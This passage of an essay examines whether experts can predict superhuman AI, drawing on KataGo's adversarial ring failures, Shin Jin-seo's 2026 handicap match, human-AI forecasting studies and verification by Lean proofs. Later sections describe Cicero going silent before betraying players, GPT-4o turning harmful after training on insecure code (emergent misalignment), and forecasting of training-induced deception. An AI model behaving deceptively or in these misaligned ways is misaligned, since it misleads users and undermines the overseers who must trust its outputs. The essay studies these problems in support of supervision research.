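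The reply gives less reason to expect that exposure will reveal rare failures. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games, and he recalls notable cases occurring in top professional play only once every few years. If a failure occurs in one game in 10,000, a player must see about 30,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A professional could easily study KataGo every day for five years without seeing that many games.

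The player must also recognise the failure. Professionals rely on KataGo to identify mistakes, but its evaluation is wrong in these positions. If a student thinks the ring is in danger while KataGo shows a 99% chance of winning, the student's years of experience suggest that KataGo is right. The error becomes visible on the screen only if the game continues until the capture.

A program's long record of good play is also weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Someone who has watched 10,000 ordinary games without a failure can reasonably conclude that failures are rare in ordinary games, but an opponent can choose positions that almost never occur by chance. Pelrine won 14 games out of 15 by deliberately causing an event that normally happens in fewer than one game in 1,000.

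People can also find failures by constructing positions instead of waiting for them to come up in games. The attack project grew out of a position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, designed to make KataGo make a mistake. Wang and colleagues show a hand-made example in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by connecting them. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two at once. Otherwise Black connects any two others. A person can follow this rule without calculating, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

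## Handicap matches and Shin Jin-seo's 2026 series against KataGo

Go professionals studied with KataGo for years without playing a serious match against it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in Seoul with a two-stone head start. He lost the first and won the next two. He did not use the rings of stones that had beaten earlier versions, so the series shows what an expert could do with knowledge from ordinary study.

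### What a handicap measures

When a machine is much stronger than its opponent, games without a handicap reveal little about how well the opponent understands it. Ke Jie of China lost all three such games against AlphaGo in 2017, but a player who understood AlphaGo much better would probably have lost all three as well.

A handicap makes the chances more even, so differences in knowledge can affect the result. Suppose an engine is 800 Elo points stronger than a professional, and studying the engine adds 50 points to the professional's strength. In even games, this raises the professional's expected score from 1.0% to 1.3%, which would take thousands of games to detect. With a handicap that makes the chances equal, the same 50 points raise the score from 50% to 57%, which could take only a few hundred games to detect.

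A single game of Go gives some information because it ends with a margin in points. If Black starts with an advantage worth 18 points and wins by 10, Black has lost a net 8 points during the game. But a player who is ahead may give up points on purpose to make the game safer, so a smaller loss doesn't always mean better play. General skill also reduces the loss, so the margin doesn't measure knowledge of the engine alone.

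### The terms of the match

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, explained the handicap in an interview with Frank Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace. Shin, playing Black, had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo also received only half a point of the usual compensation for playing second. Morse counts this as one and a half free moves, worth about 18 points. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, put Shin's starting lead at 18.5 points. Other estimates range from 17 to 19.

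Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and a professional placed its stones on the board, according to *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026) in the South Korean sports daily 일간스포츠. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 adds that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

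Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win. He also received a car for winning at least two games, so he had good reason to take the match seriously.

Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course that reviews the games, says the handicap and time limits were an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances. Professionals usually do much worse than that with two stones. Morse estimates that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals on the Fox server, and slightly fewer against the very best. Those games are casual, with one minute per move. According to Yonhap, as relayed in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), most people in the Go world thought before the series that even one win would be a success for Shin.

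Shin would have won at least two of the three games only about 3% of the time if his chance of winning each game had been 10%, and about 22% of the time if it had been 30%. The result suggests that he did better than professionals usually do against FineArt, but three games are too few to show how much better, because two wins in three are statistically compatible with a winning chance anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

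An engine's estimate of the starting position was even less useful as a forecast. It gave Shin a 99% chance of winning because such estimates assume that both sides play about as well as the engine.

### How KataGo learned to play with a handicap

An engine that starts far behind can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. But if it chooses its moves assuming perfect replies, it avoids moves that would work only if the opponent replied badly.

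Suppose KataGo can choose between a quiet move, which changes nothing, and a trap. The trap loses one point if the opponent answers correctly and gains ten if not. If the opponent finds the answer 99% of the time, the trap loses almost 0.9 points on average, so the quiet move is better. If the opponent finds it only 70% of the time, the trap gains an average of 2.3 points.

KataGo can take this into account because it trained partly on unequal games. Morse describes games in which one copy of KataGo could search more than the other. For example, one might examine 800 continuations per move and the other 50, a difference of four doublings. The stronger copy learned which aggressive moves work against an opponent that searches less, and the weaker copy learned to play against one that searches more.

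For a handicap game, the operator can set KataGo to play as if it had this advantage. This setting, called the playout doubling advantage, tends to produce unusual, complicated moves that KataGo would not otherwise play.

But a human professional can make different mistakes from a KataGo copy with less search. The copy may miss a long sequence that the professional has memorised, while the professional may misjudge a position that the copy evaluates well. The training therefore teaches KataGo to exploit a weaker opponent, but not specifically a human one.

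### Game 1: a strange move and a wrong inference

On move 3 of the first game, KataGo approached one of Shin's corner stones from unusually far away. According to Morse, Shin said afterwards that he took this as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves. He responded by playing too defensively. Later he felt he had to make up for it, so he moved into the centre and started a fight, which he lost.

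Shin's estimated chance of winning began to fall from 99% after move 70, and KataGo had taken the lead by move 102. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

Morse thought KataGo's handicap setting was on when it played the strange move, but later told Lantz that the setting had been off, as had the feature that lets KataGo compute during Shin's turns. Morse had talked at length with David Wu, KataGo's developer, during the series. Morse also says the sponsors may turn both features on for a second match in 2027, which fits this account.

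The move itself is evidence that the setting was on. KataGo's search has a small random element, so it could in theory have chosen the move without the setting, but Morse considers this "astoundingly unlikely". The setting was still probably off, though Morse's account is second-hand and doesn't explain the move.

Shin's inference was reasonable even if it was wrong. Suppose he thought beforehand the setting was equally likely to be on or off. Suppose also that KataGo plays such a move in one game in 100 with the setting on and one in 10,000 with it off. After seeing the move, he should have been 99% sure the setting was on. Kasparov's team similarly looked for a reason behind Deep Blue's random rook move in 1997.

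Shin knew KataGo well enough to recognise that the move was unusual for it, which many weaker players could not have done. But he then had to predict how it would play for the rest of the game, and what he knew of its usual style no longer seemed to apply. His response may have hurt his chances more than the move did, because his lead was still safe, by the engine's estimate, when he began to change his own style.

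### Game 2: predicting about 25 replies in a row

In the second game, Shin steered the lower right corner into the Flying Dagger (also called the flying knife), the complicated joseki that had caused trouble for earlier programs. The sequence lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. His estimated winning chance stayed at 99% throughout.

Most joseki would not have worked as well. Morse explains that strong programs often stop a standard sequence halfway to play elsewhere, or combine parts of several sequences depending on the rest of the board. A professional who has memorised a joseki from KataGo therefore can't count on KataGo to finish it. The Flying Dagger is one of the few joseki in which each side has to answer most of the other's moves.

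The difference matters because the sequence contained about 25 replies by KataGo. If Shin had a 98% chance of predicting each reply, independently of the others, he had a 60% chance of predicting them all. At 90% per reply, that chance would have been only 7%. He made a long forecast possible by choosing a position in which KataGo had few good alternatives.

Shin also used up space that KataGo needed to catch up. If he lost an average of 0.14 points on each move he had to find himself, he would lose about 20 points over 145 moves, more than his head start. If he played 25 of those moves from memory without losing anything, he would lose only about 17 points and win narrowly.

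Morse suggests that KataGo entered the joseki because it predicted that a human would find the complications hard. This doesn't fit well with Morse's view that the handicap setting was off, since KataGo would then have modeled its opponent as equally strong. A simpler explanation is that KataGo evaluated the joseki as locally fair. That evaluation would not have accounted for Shin having studied the answers with KataGo itself.

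After the joseki, Shin had no established sequence to follow. He attacked a large group of white stones in the centre and cut it off from its neighbours at move 160. His estimated lead grew from six points to eight, but his winning chance fell below 99% for the first time, to 98%. The cut gained territory but made the position harder to control. His winning chance later dropped to 89% before he found the right sequence.

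Shin told reporters that at one point he thought he was going to lose. He may not have misjudged the position, because his own chance of surviving the complications was probably lower than the engine's 89%.

He won by 4.5 points after about four hours and 50 minutes. 羊城晚报 gives the length as 299 moves, but 일간스포츠's *'신공지능' 신진서, AI 카타고에 반격…최종 3국서 승부 가린다* (2026), other Korean reports, and the Yonhap report relayed by IT之家 all give 290, so 299 is probably an error.

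### Game 3: giving up points for safety

KataGo opened the third game differently from the first two, and Shin again chose a solid reply. He had planned to avoid fights and hold secure territory. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a large area across the top and centre. He then turned this area into territory without a major battle, counting the score repeatedly until the end.

Shin won the last game by 11.5 points in 221 moves, and his estimated winning chance never fell below 99%. The game took about three hours and 20 minutes. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes the series as a "3-hour match", which fits only this game. It also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Kellin Pelrine and others had already beaten the program by attacking its rings of stones. Korean reports say more narrowly that Shin was the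 first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap.

| Game | Moves | Result | Shin's net loss from an 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | Shin resigned | No final score |
| 2 | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 points |
| 3 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 points |

Shin lost an average of about 0.1 points per move in game 2 and 0.06 in game 3. Morse saw no clear mistakes by Shin in game 3 and thinks he intentionally gave up some of the seven points to simplify the position.

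Moving first is also worth about seven points. Morse thinks it is absurd to infer from the match result that Shin could have kept an even game close if he had moved first and KataGo had received no compensation. A player who starts 18.5 points ahead can choose safe moves that would be too slow in an even game. Without that lead, Shin would probably have needed to enter the kind of fight he lost in game 1.

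### What Shin used

Shin's knowledge of KataGo served him in different ways over the series.

| Knowledge | Example | When it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised sequence | The replies in the Flying Dagger | While KataGo follows the studied line |
| Forecast of results | Complicated fights favour KataGo | Against most stronger programs |
| General understanding | Which points to give up for a simpler position | In many positions, against humans and programs |

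The Flying Dagger is the clearest case of exact move prediction, but Shin was relying on a local heuristic, because he had brought the game to a position he had studied. A professional who already knows the joseki from preparing for human opponents can use it without any special understanding of how KataGo plays.

The forecast that fights favour the machine applied much more widely. 羊城晚报 explains that when a strong program starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. The opponent may have no idea what the answer is. This is Vingean uncertainty, and it helped Shin choose a strategy because expecting a bad result was enough reason to avoid a fight.

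But the forecast was not always right, as Shin survived the fight in the centre in game 2. The rule could also have made him too cautious in game 1, where he felt that his defensive play forced him to take greater risks later. A player who knows that complications favour KataGo still has to judge how much territory to give up to avoid them.

Shin's choices in game 3 depended on this judgment, most of which he could have developed against human opponents, since holding a lead by simplifying is an ordinary skill. He told reporters that he had played his own game instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). His years of study may still have mattered, because "his own game" already included what he had learned from programs.

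Morse says that when Shin reviewed his world championship games for Baduk TV, a South Korean Go channel, he sometimes rejected KataGo's recommended move as an error and named a better one. This suggests that he knew some positions in which the program goes wrong. The evidence would be stronger if someone had checked his corrections with a much deeper search and counted how often he was right. Shin also made these corrections after seeing KataGo's choice, which is easier than predicting the mistake.

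The series did not require Shin to state what KataGo would do next. He could have won game 3 while predicting few of its moves, as long as he answered them well. Writing down a prediction before each KataGo move would have been impractical in a prize match, but other professionals could do it while replaying the games.

### One teacher's view of reading and judgment

Go players distinguish reading (calculating sequences of moves) from judging who is better in the resulting positions. Morse thinks Shin read at least as well as KataGo in all three games but judged positions less accurately. For example, Shin might calculate two long continuations correctly and see that he is ahead in both, but not know whether he leads by seven points or nine. KataGo can compare the resulting positions much more precisely.

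If this is right, it would help explain why an expert can fail to predict an engine's choice but understand it afterwards. Many of the resulting errors would lose only a fraction of a point each, and Morse says programs usually beat humans because small losses like these slowly add up.

This is one teacher's opinion, and the games aren't a clear test of it. Shin succeeded in the fight in game 2, which supports it, but he lost the fight in game 1. KataGo also had only 20 seconds to search. Reading and judgment are hard to separate in any fight, because a player has to judge the position at the end of each line to decide which lines to read further.

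A test could use two sets of positions. In one, every line would end in a definite capture or escape, so judgment would hardly matter. In the other, the lines would be short but end in positions that are hard to compare. If Morse is right, Shin should match KataGo in the first set and fall behind in the second.

### Did the time limits and settings decide the match?

The 20-second limit alone is unlikely to explain Shin's result, though one objection is that he faced a weakened KataGo. On this hardware, KataGo could probably examine tens of thousands of positions per move, and Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 version was already superhuman at about 128 positions per move. More search would have helped somewhat. During game 2, people who ran KataGo at home with more time sometimes got different moves from the ones it played in the match.

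Stopping KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns may have mattered more. In game 2, KataGo used at most about 48 minutes, which leaves around four hours for Shin, or an average of 100 seconds per move. Calculating during those turns as well could have given KataGo up to six times as much computing time, though some of it would have been wasted on moves Shin didn't play.

The handicap setting could have made the biggest difference. Without it, nothing steered KataGo toward moves that a human would find difficult, even though it started far behind. Morse thinks KataGo might have won game 2 with the setting on. Shin also had much more time than professionals get in FineArt's casual games, so those games are a poor baseline for judging how much better he did than other players.

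These points limit the conclusions about the gap in strength between Shin and KataGo. Shin said he was sure that he had narrowed the gap, but did not claim to have beaten AI (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*). These points do less to explain why he lost the first game and won the next two, since all three had the same published conditions. He changed his strategy after game 1, but chance may also have played a part.

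The most important question for prediction is whether his methods would still work under other settings. Morse reports that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year. In 2027 they may keep the two stones but turn on the handicap setting and let KataGo compute during the human's turns. If Shin plays again and loses, the result won't show which change was responsible. Playing some games with only one of the changes would help separate their effects.

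### Piece odds against Leela Chess Zero

In chess, the stronger side can give a handicap by starting without a piece, from a knight up to a rook or a queen. As in Go, the weaker player tries to reach a simple position before the engine can make up the difference. Equal exchanges help because an extra knight matters more when few other pieces remain.

Ordinary engines were not especially good at stopping this plan. In 2016 Nakamura played four games against Komodo, then one of the strongest engines, with small advantages such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost the fourth. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. The players and time limits differed, but the results suggest that an extra knight was enough for a grandmaster who knew how to simplify.

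Leela Chess Zero's developers and contributors have since trained networks for odds games, and strong players can play them on Lichess. These networks reportedly beat many grandmasters in fast games, even when they start without a knight. They avoid exchanges that would help the human, and they set traps that the human can escape only by finding a precise reply several moves deep.

Chess grandmasters given an extra knight had learned to beat an engine by exchanging pieces, but this worked partly because of how the engine chose its moves. When developers trained a network for the handicap, the same lead became much harder to hold. A handicap lead in Go might likewise be harder to hold against a KataGo trained more thoroughly against human opponents, so Shin's result may not carry over to such a version.

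It is unclear whether grandmasters' scores against the odds networks have risen with practice. In a fair comparison, the same players would play hundreds of games against one version of Leela, at the same odds and time limit. They could then play a new version to see whether any improvement carried over. Even if their scores rose, they might only have become more careful with an extra piece. To find out whether they had learned to predict Leela, researchers could stop some games just before it sets a trap and ask the grandmaster where the trap will be.

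## Whether people learn to predict AI systems outside games, 2018 to 2026

Outside games, researchers don't have decades of records to study, and most experiments on how well people predict AI systems last about an hour. But researchers can ask people directly what a system will do and check their answers. They can also separate people's knowledge of the system from their skill at the task, which is hard to do with game records.

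### Learning where an adviser goes wrong

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play inspectors on an assembly line. In each round, players saw an object, such as a blue square, and an AI adviser called Marvin labelled it defective or not defective. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to recognise defects, but Marvin's mistakes followed a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square.

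Players earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's label when it was right and lost 16 cents for accepting it when it was wrong. They could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would average 3.2 cents per round.

Players learned when to distrust Marvin, and their scores rose and then levelled off. Conditions were close to ideal, since the rule was simple and players got feedback after every decision. Bansal and colleagues also found that rules were easier to learn when they involved fewer features and had no random exceptions.

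### When a better version makes the team worse

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version made mistakes only on objects the old one also got wrong, such as small blue squares. In another, it made mistakes on objects the old version had labelled correctly.

Suppose a player keeps distrusting Marvin on the same 20% of objects. If all the new version's mistakes are among those objects, the player still earns 3.2 cents per round. If they are all among the other 80%, the player accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100 rounds, and earns 0.2 cents per round.

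In the experiment, teams given a more accurate version of Marvin that made new kinds of mistakes scored lower than teams that kept the old version. Players had to relearn when to distrust Marvin. Kasparov had a similar problem in 1997, when he expected Deep Blue to play like its 1996 version.

Ordinary training can easily produce an update that is more accurate overall but wrong on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of programs to predict criminal reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first program and 5,000 for the second. The second was always more accurate overall, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had predicted correctly.

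They proposed adding a penalty for new mistakes during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. Up to a point this reduced accuracy only slightly, but keeping nearly all of them reduced it more.

### From explanations to lessons about failures

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people predict an AI system. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reviews the discouraging early results. Studies in 2019 and 2020 found that people struggled to predict when a system would make a mistake. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could lead people to trust wrong outputs.

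Later researchers tried teaching people where a system fails. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find patterns in a system's mistakes and describe them in words. Learning these descriptions made people more accurate when they classified images with help from a vision program, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model.

Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may know the model will fail without knowing the right answer, so they repeated the experiment with a different question. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

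Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large. But they had all seen the questions before, and the study had no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time. The results also varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Correct forecasts before the lesson | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
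| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each row depends on very few questions. Stringham and colleagues think participants did worse in some subjects because they applied the descriptions to the wrong questions. The lessons had taught them rules of thumb that worked only for some questions, and they couldn't always tell which ones.

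Better models may also have fewer simple patterns in their mistakes to teach people. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong, excluding one skill with 0% accuracy. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a person who learned to distrust it on that skill would have no warning of almost nine-tenths of its mistakes.

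### What people infer from one answer

Most users never get a list of a model's weaknesses. They see it answer some questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks:

1. A participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly.
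2. The participant saw how a model had answered a different question.
3. The participant could then revise the estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on the responses could often predict which pairs would lead to a change. It predicted more changes after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These inferences work well for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but can fail for language models. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and always gets correct answers. A user who sees B succeed at multivariable calculus trusts it with all three subjects and gets wrong answers in single-variable calculus. B's user therefore gets more wrong answers than A's, although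 B can do everything A can.

Vafa and colleagues measured how well eight models matched people's expectations. If b is a person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, the score for a question is

b if the answer is right, or α(1 − b) if it is wrong.

They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α depends on how sure a person must be before using the model. It is 1 for someone who needs to be at least 50% sure, and 99 for someone who needs to be 99% sure.

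| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the strongest of the eight models. It matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted far more than right ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about larger models after short interactions.

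The second result is less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model got wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for GPT-4 and only a point or two lower for Alpaca. The rescaling also removes most of the effect of how many mistakes a model makes, so GPT-4 could still cause less harm overall by making fewer of them. The confidence figures are estimates from the small language model, based on seeing a single answer.

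Other evidence suggests that people are poor at predicting AI systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. It also cites a finding that people's predictions become less reliable as systems become more capable.

### Judging an answer after seeing it

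People also have trouble judging a language model's answer after reading it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct.

The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

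Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the two models that answered multiple-choice questions were right only 50% and 55% of the time. Someone used to easier questions would reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

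Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at recognising mistakes. Wording that reflected the model's own probabilities, such as "I am not sure", improved both calibration and recognition of mistakes. Participants could tell from this wording which answers to doubt without having to learn anything about the model.

A participant who already knew the correct answer could do well in this experiment without knowing anything about language models. The other experiments differ in how much it helps to know the system.

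| Experiment | What people judged | Could knowledge of the task be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether to accept Marvin's label | No, because the correct labels were random |
| Stringham and colleagues | Whether to use the AI for a question | Partly, if hard questions were also hard for the AI |
| Vafa and colleagues | Whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly | Partly, for the same reason |
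| Steyvers and colleagues | Whether an answer was correct | Yes, if they knew the right answer |

Only the experiment with Marvin clearly isolates knowledge of the system, but Marvin was much simpler than a language model.

### Do heavy users predict better?

It is hard to find any study that has tracked the same people's forecasts of a language model over weeks or months. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for research on how repeated use and software updates affect people's trust. Some studies compare experienced users with beginners, but they don't measure users' forecasts.

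*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) analysed a large collection of chatbot conversations. Skilled users attempted more complex tasks than beginners and ran into more failures. At least one sign of failure appeared in 64% of skilled users' conversations. But 59% of their failures were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least skilled users. Skilled users may be better at noticing mistakes, or their tasks may make mistakes easier to see, but noticing a failure is easier than predicting it.

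In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), misleading descriptions of a model affected frequent chatbot users about as much as other people. The researchers told 162 participants that they would be using a stronger model than the one they actually got, a weaker one, or the correct one. Before starting, participants who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three short tasks but did not close. The quality of participants' work depended on the real model, not on the description. These ratings are general impressions, though, and someone who misjudges a model's intelligence might still predict its answers well.

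*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people judged a chatbot's traits less accurately after talking to it. The 246 participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, such as empathy and toxicity, then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. On a scale from −1 to 1, their typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for a chatbot with ordinary instructions and from 0.63 to 0.71 for one that could play different characters. Participants who completed two sessions without extra help became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

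The researchers calculated the "correct" ratings from activity inside the chatbot's neural network, not from what it wrote. One participant called a chatbot very kind and empathetic. Its replies read as supportive, but its internal empathy score was negative throughout the conversation. The participant may have been right about the chatbot's behaviour and wrong only about the internal score. The study is therefore weak evidence that conversation makes people worse at predicting what a chatbot will say.

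### Results that surprised researchers

AI researchers have far more experience with these systems than ordinary users, but they too can fail to predict them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The team says it discovered this by coincidence.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various plausible results, including the real ones. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to the team's description, quoted by Boing Boing (2025). Mixing in alternatives was a good precaution, because people often think they would have predicted a result once they know it. But the team chose to run the survey on a result that had already surprised them, so the survey doesn't show how well researchers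 predict more typical experiments.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested predictions of this kind more systematically, although their forecasters were AI systems instead of people. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would noticeably increase a particular bad behaviour, such as deception. The final test used new data and new, stronger models, so a forecaster could not succeed by memorising results from the earlier examples.

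Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUC scores from 0.48 to 0.65. A specialised forecaster reached 0.80. It combined four pieces of information:

- how often the bad behaviour had appeared in earlier training runs
- how strongly the new data encouraged it
- how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour in general
- how often the model already behaved that way before training.

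The specialised forecaster was still far from perfect. Chen and colleagues also calculated its Brier score, which was 0.134. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the behaviour increased, 0 if not), so lower is better. The behaviour increased in about 22% of cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17. The result still shows that a forecaster can use records of earlier models to predict some failures in new ones. Researchers might do better with such records too, but the experiment did not test this.

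### Why a collection of surprises cannot give a rate

The 2026 collection *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised people, often their own developers. In one, Dharna and colleagues describe programs that learned to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each can gain by defecting alone. Programs that learned independently kept defecting. The researchers then built programs that accounted for how their choices would affect the other player's learning, and were surprised when these learned tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

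Meta trained Cicero, its program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, to send messages that matched its plans, so it rarely lied. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, noticed that it sometimes stopped writing to players it was about to betray. Later it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. Cicero had drafted honest messages, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position. Anyone who knows how the filter works can explain the silence in hindsight.

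These cases show that developers can know how a system learns without knowing what it will learn, but the collection includes only surprises, so it can't show how often this happens. More than 100 researchers contributed to the work it describes. If 100 researchers had each run 100 experiments, 26 surprises would be a rate of 0.26%. With 10,000 experiments each, the rate would be 0.0026%. The real rate could also be much higher, since researchers may have forgotten, not reported, or not noticed some surprises.

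To measure the rate, developers would have to write down a prediction before each experiment and count every result, including the ones they predicted correctly. If they also gave probabilities, researchers could check whether developers become better calibrated as they gain experience with a system, and whether that improvement carries over to the next version.

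## What the record implies for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors

Supervisors usually have to decide whether to accept an output the system has already produced, and seldom have to predict it. Experts' limited success at predicting superhuman moves would therefore matter much less if they could reliably judge those moves afterwards, but how well anyone can do that depends on the task.

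### Accepting an answer that nobody predicted

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but a laptop can multiply two proposed factors in an instant. A person can check the factors this way without knowing how the system found them.

Mathematical proofs have the same property when they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of new results from an internal model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the release contained 372 results, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

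The model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced a result on roughly one in eleven. Nobody had to predict which problems would yield results, because users can discard any proof that Lean rejects and lose only the cost of the attempt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Lean can verify a result even when experts expected the opposite. Later in October, OpenAI's models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that researchers had generally believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers relied on it. Most experts would probably have predicted that it was true, but Lean accepted the proof that it was false.

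People still have to check that the statement Lean has proved is the one they meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every number of a certain kind is even, but mistypes the definition so that no such numbers exist. The formal statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

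A Lean proof may also cover only some of the claims that come with it. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof does not cover.

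### Tasks without a reliable check

Most of a chess engine's recommendations have no comparable proof. A player can confirm a short forced checkmate by going through the replies, but a quiet move may be best for reasons that take thousands of variations to establish. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) relates this to computational complexity. Researchers believe that evaluating game positions in general lies outside NP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Some good moves may therefore have no short explanation.

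Outside games, the check is often another expert's judgment. The announcement that included the exponential time hypothesis also covered a result in theoretical physics. 杨 reports that OpenAI had the mathematics and computer science results checked in Lean, while experts including a Nobel laureate were reviewing the physics. Even expert review may reveal little about whether a business strategy or research plan is good, because the results take years to appear and nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative.

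A supervisor can sometimes get strong evidence by combining checks that are each unreliable. Suppose a colour-blind person wants to know whether two balls differ in colour, as a friend claims. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend which happened. A friend who can't see any difference will guess correctly half the time and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds, so ten correct answers give the colour-blind person strong evidence of a difference they can't see.

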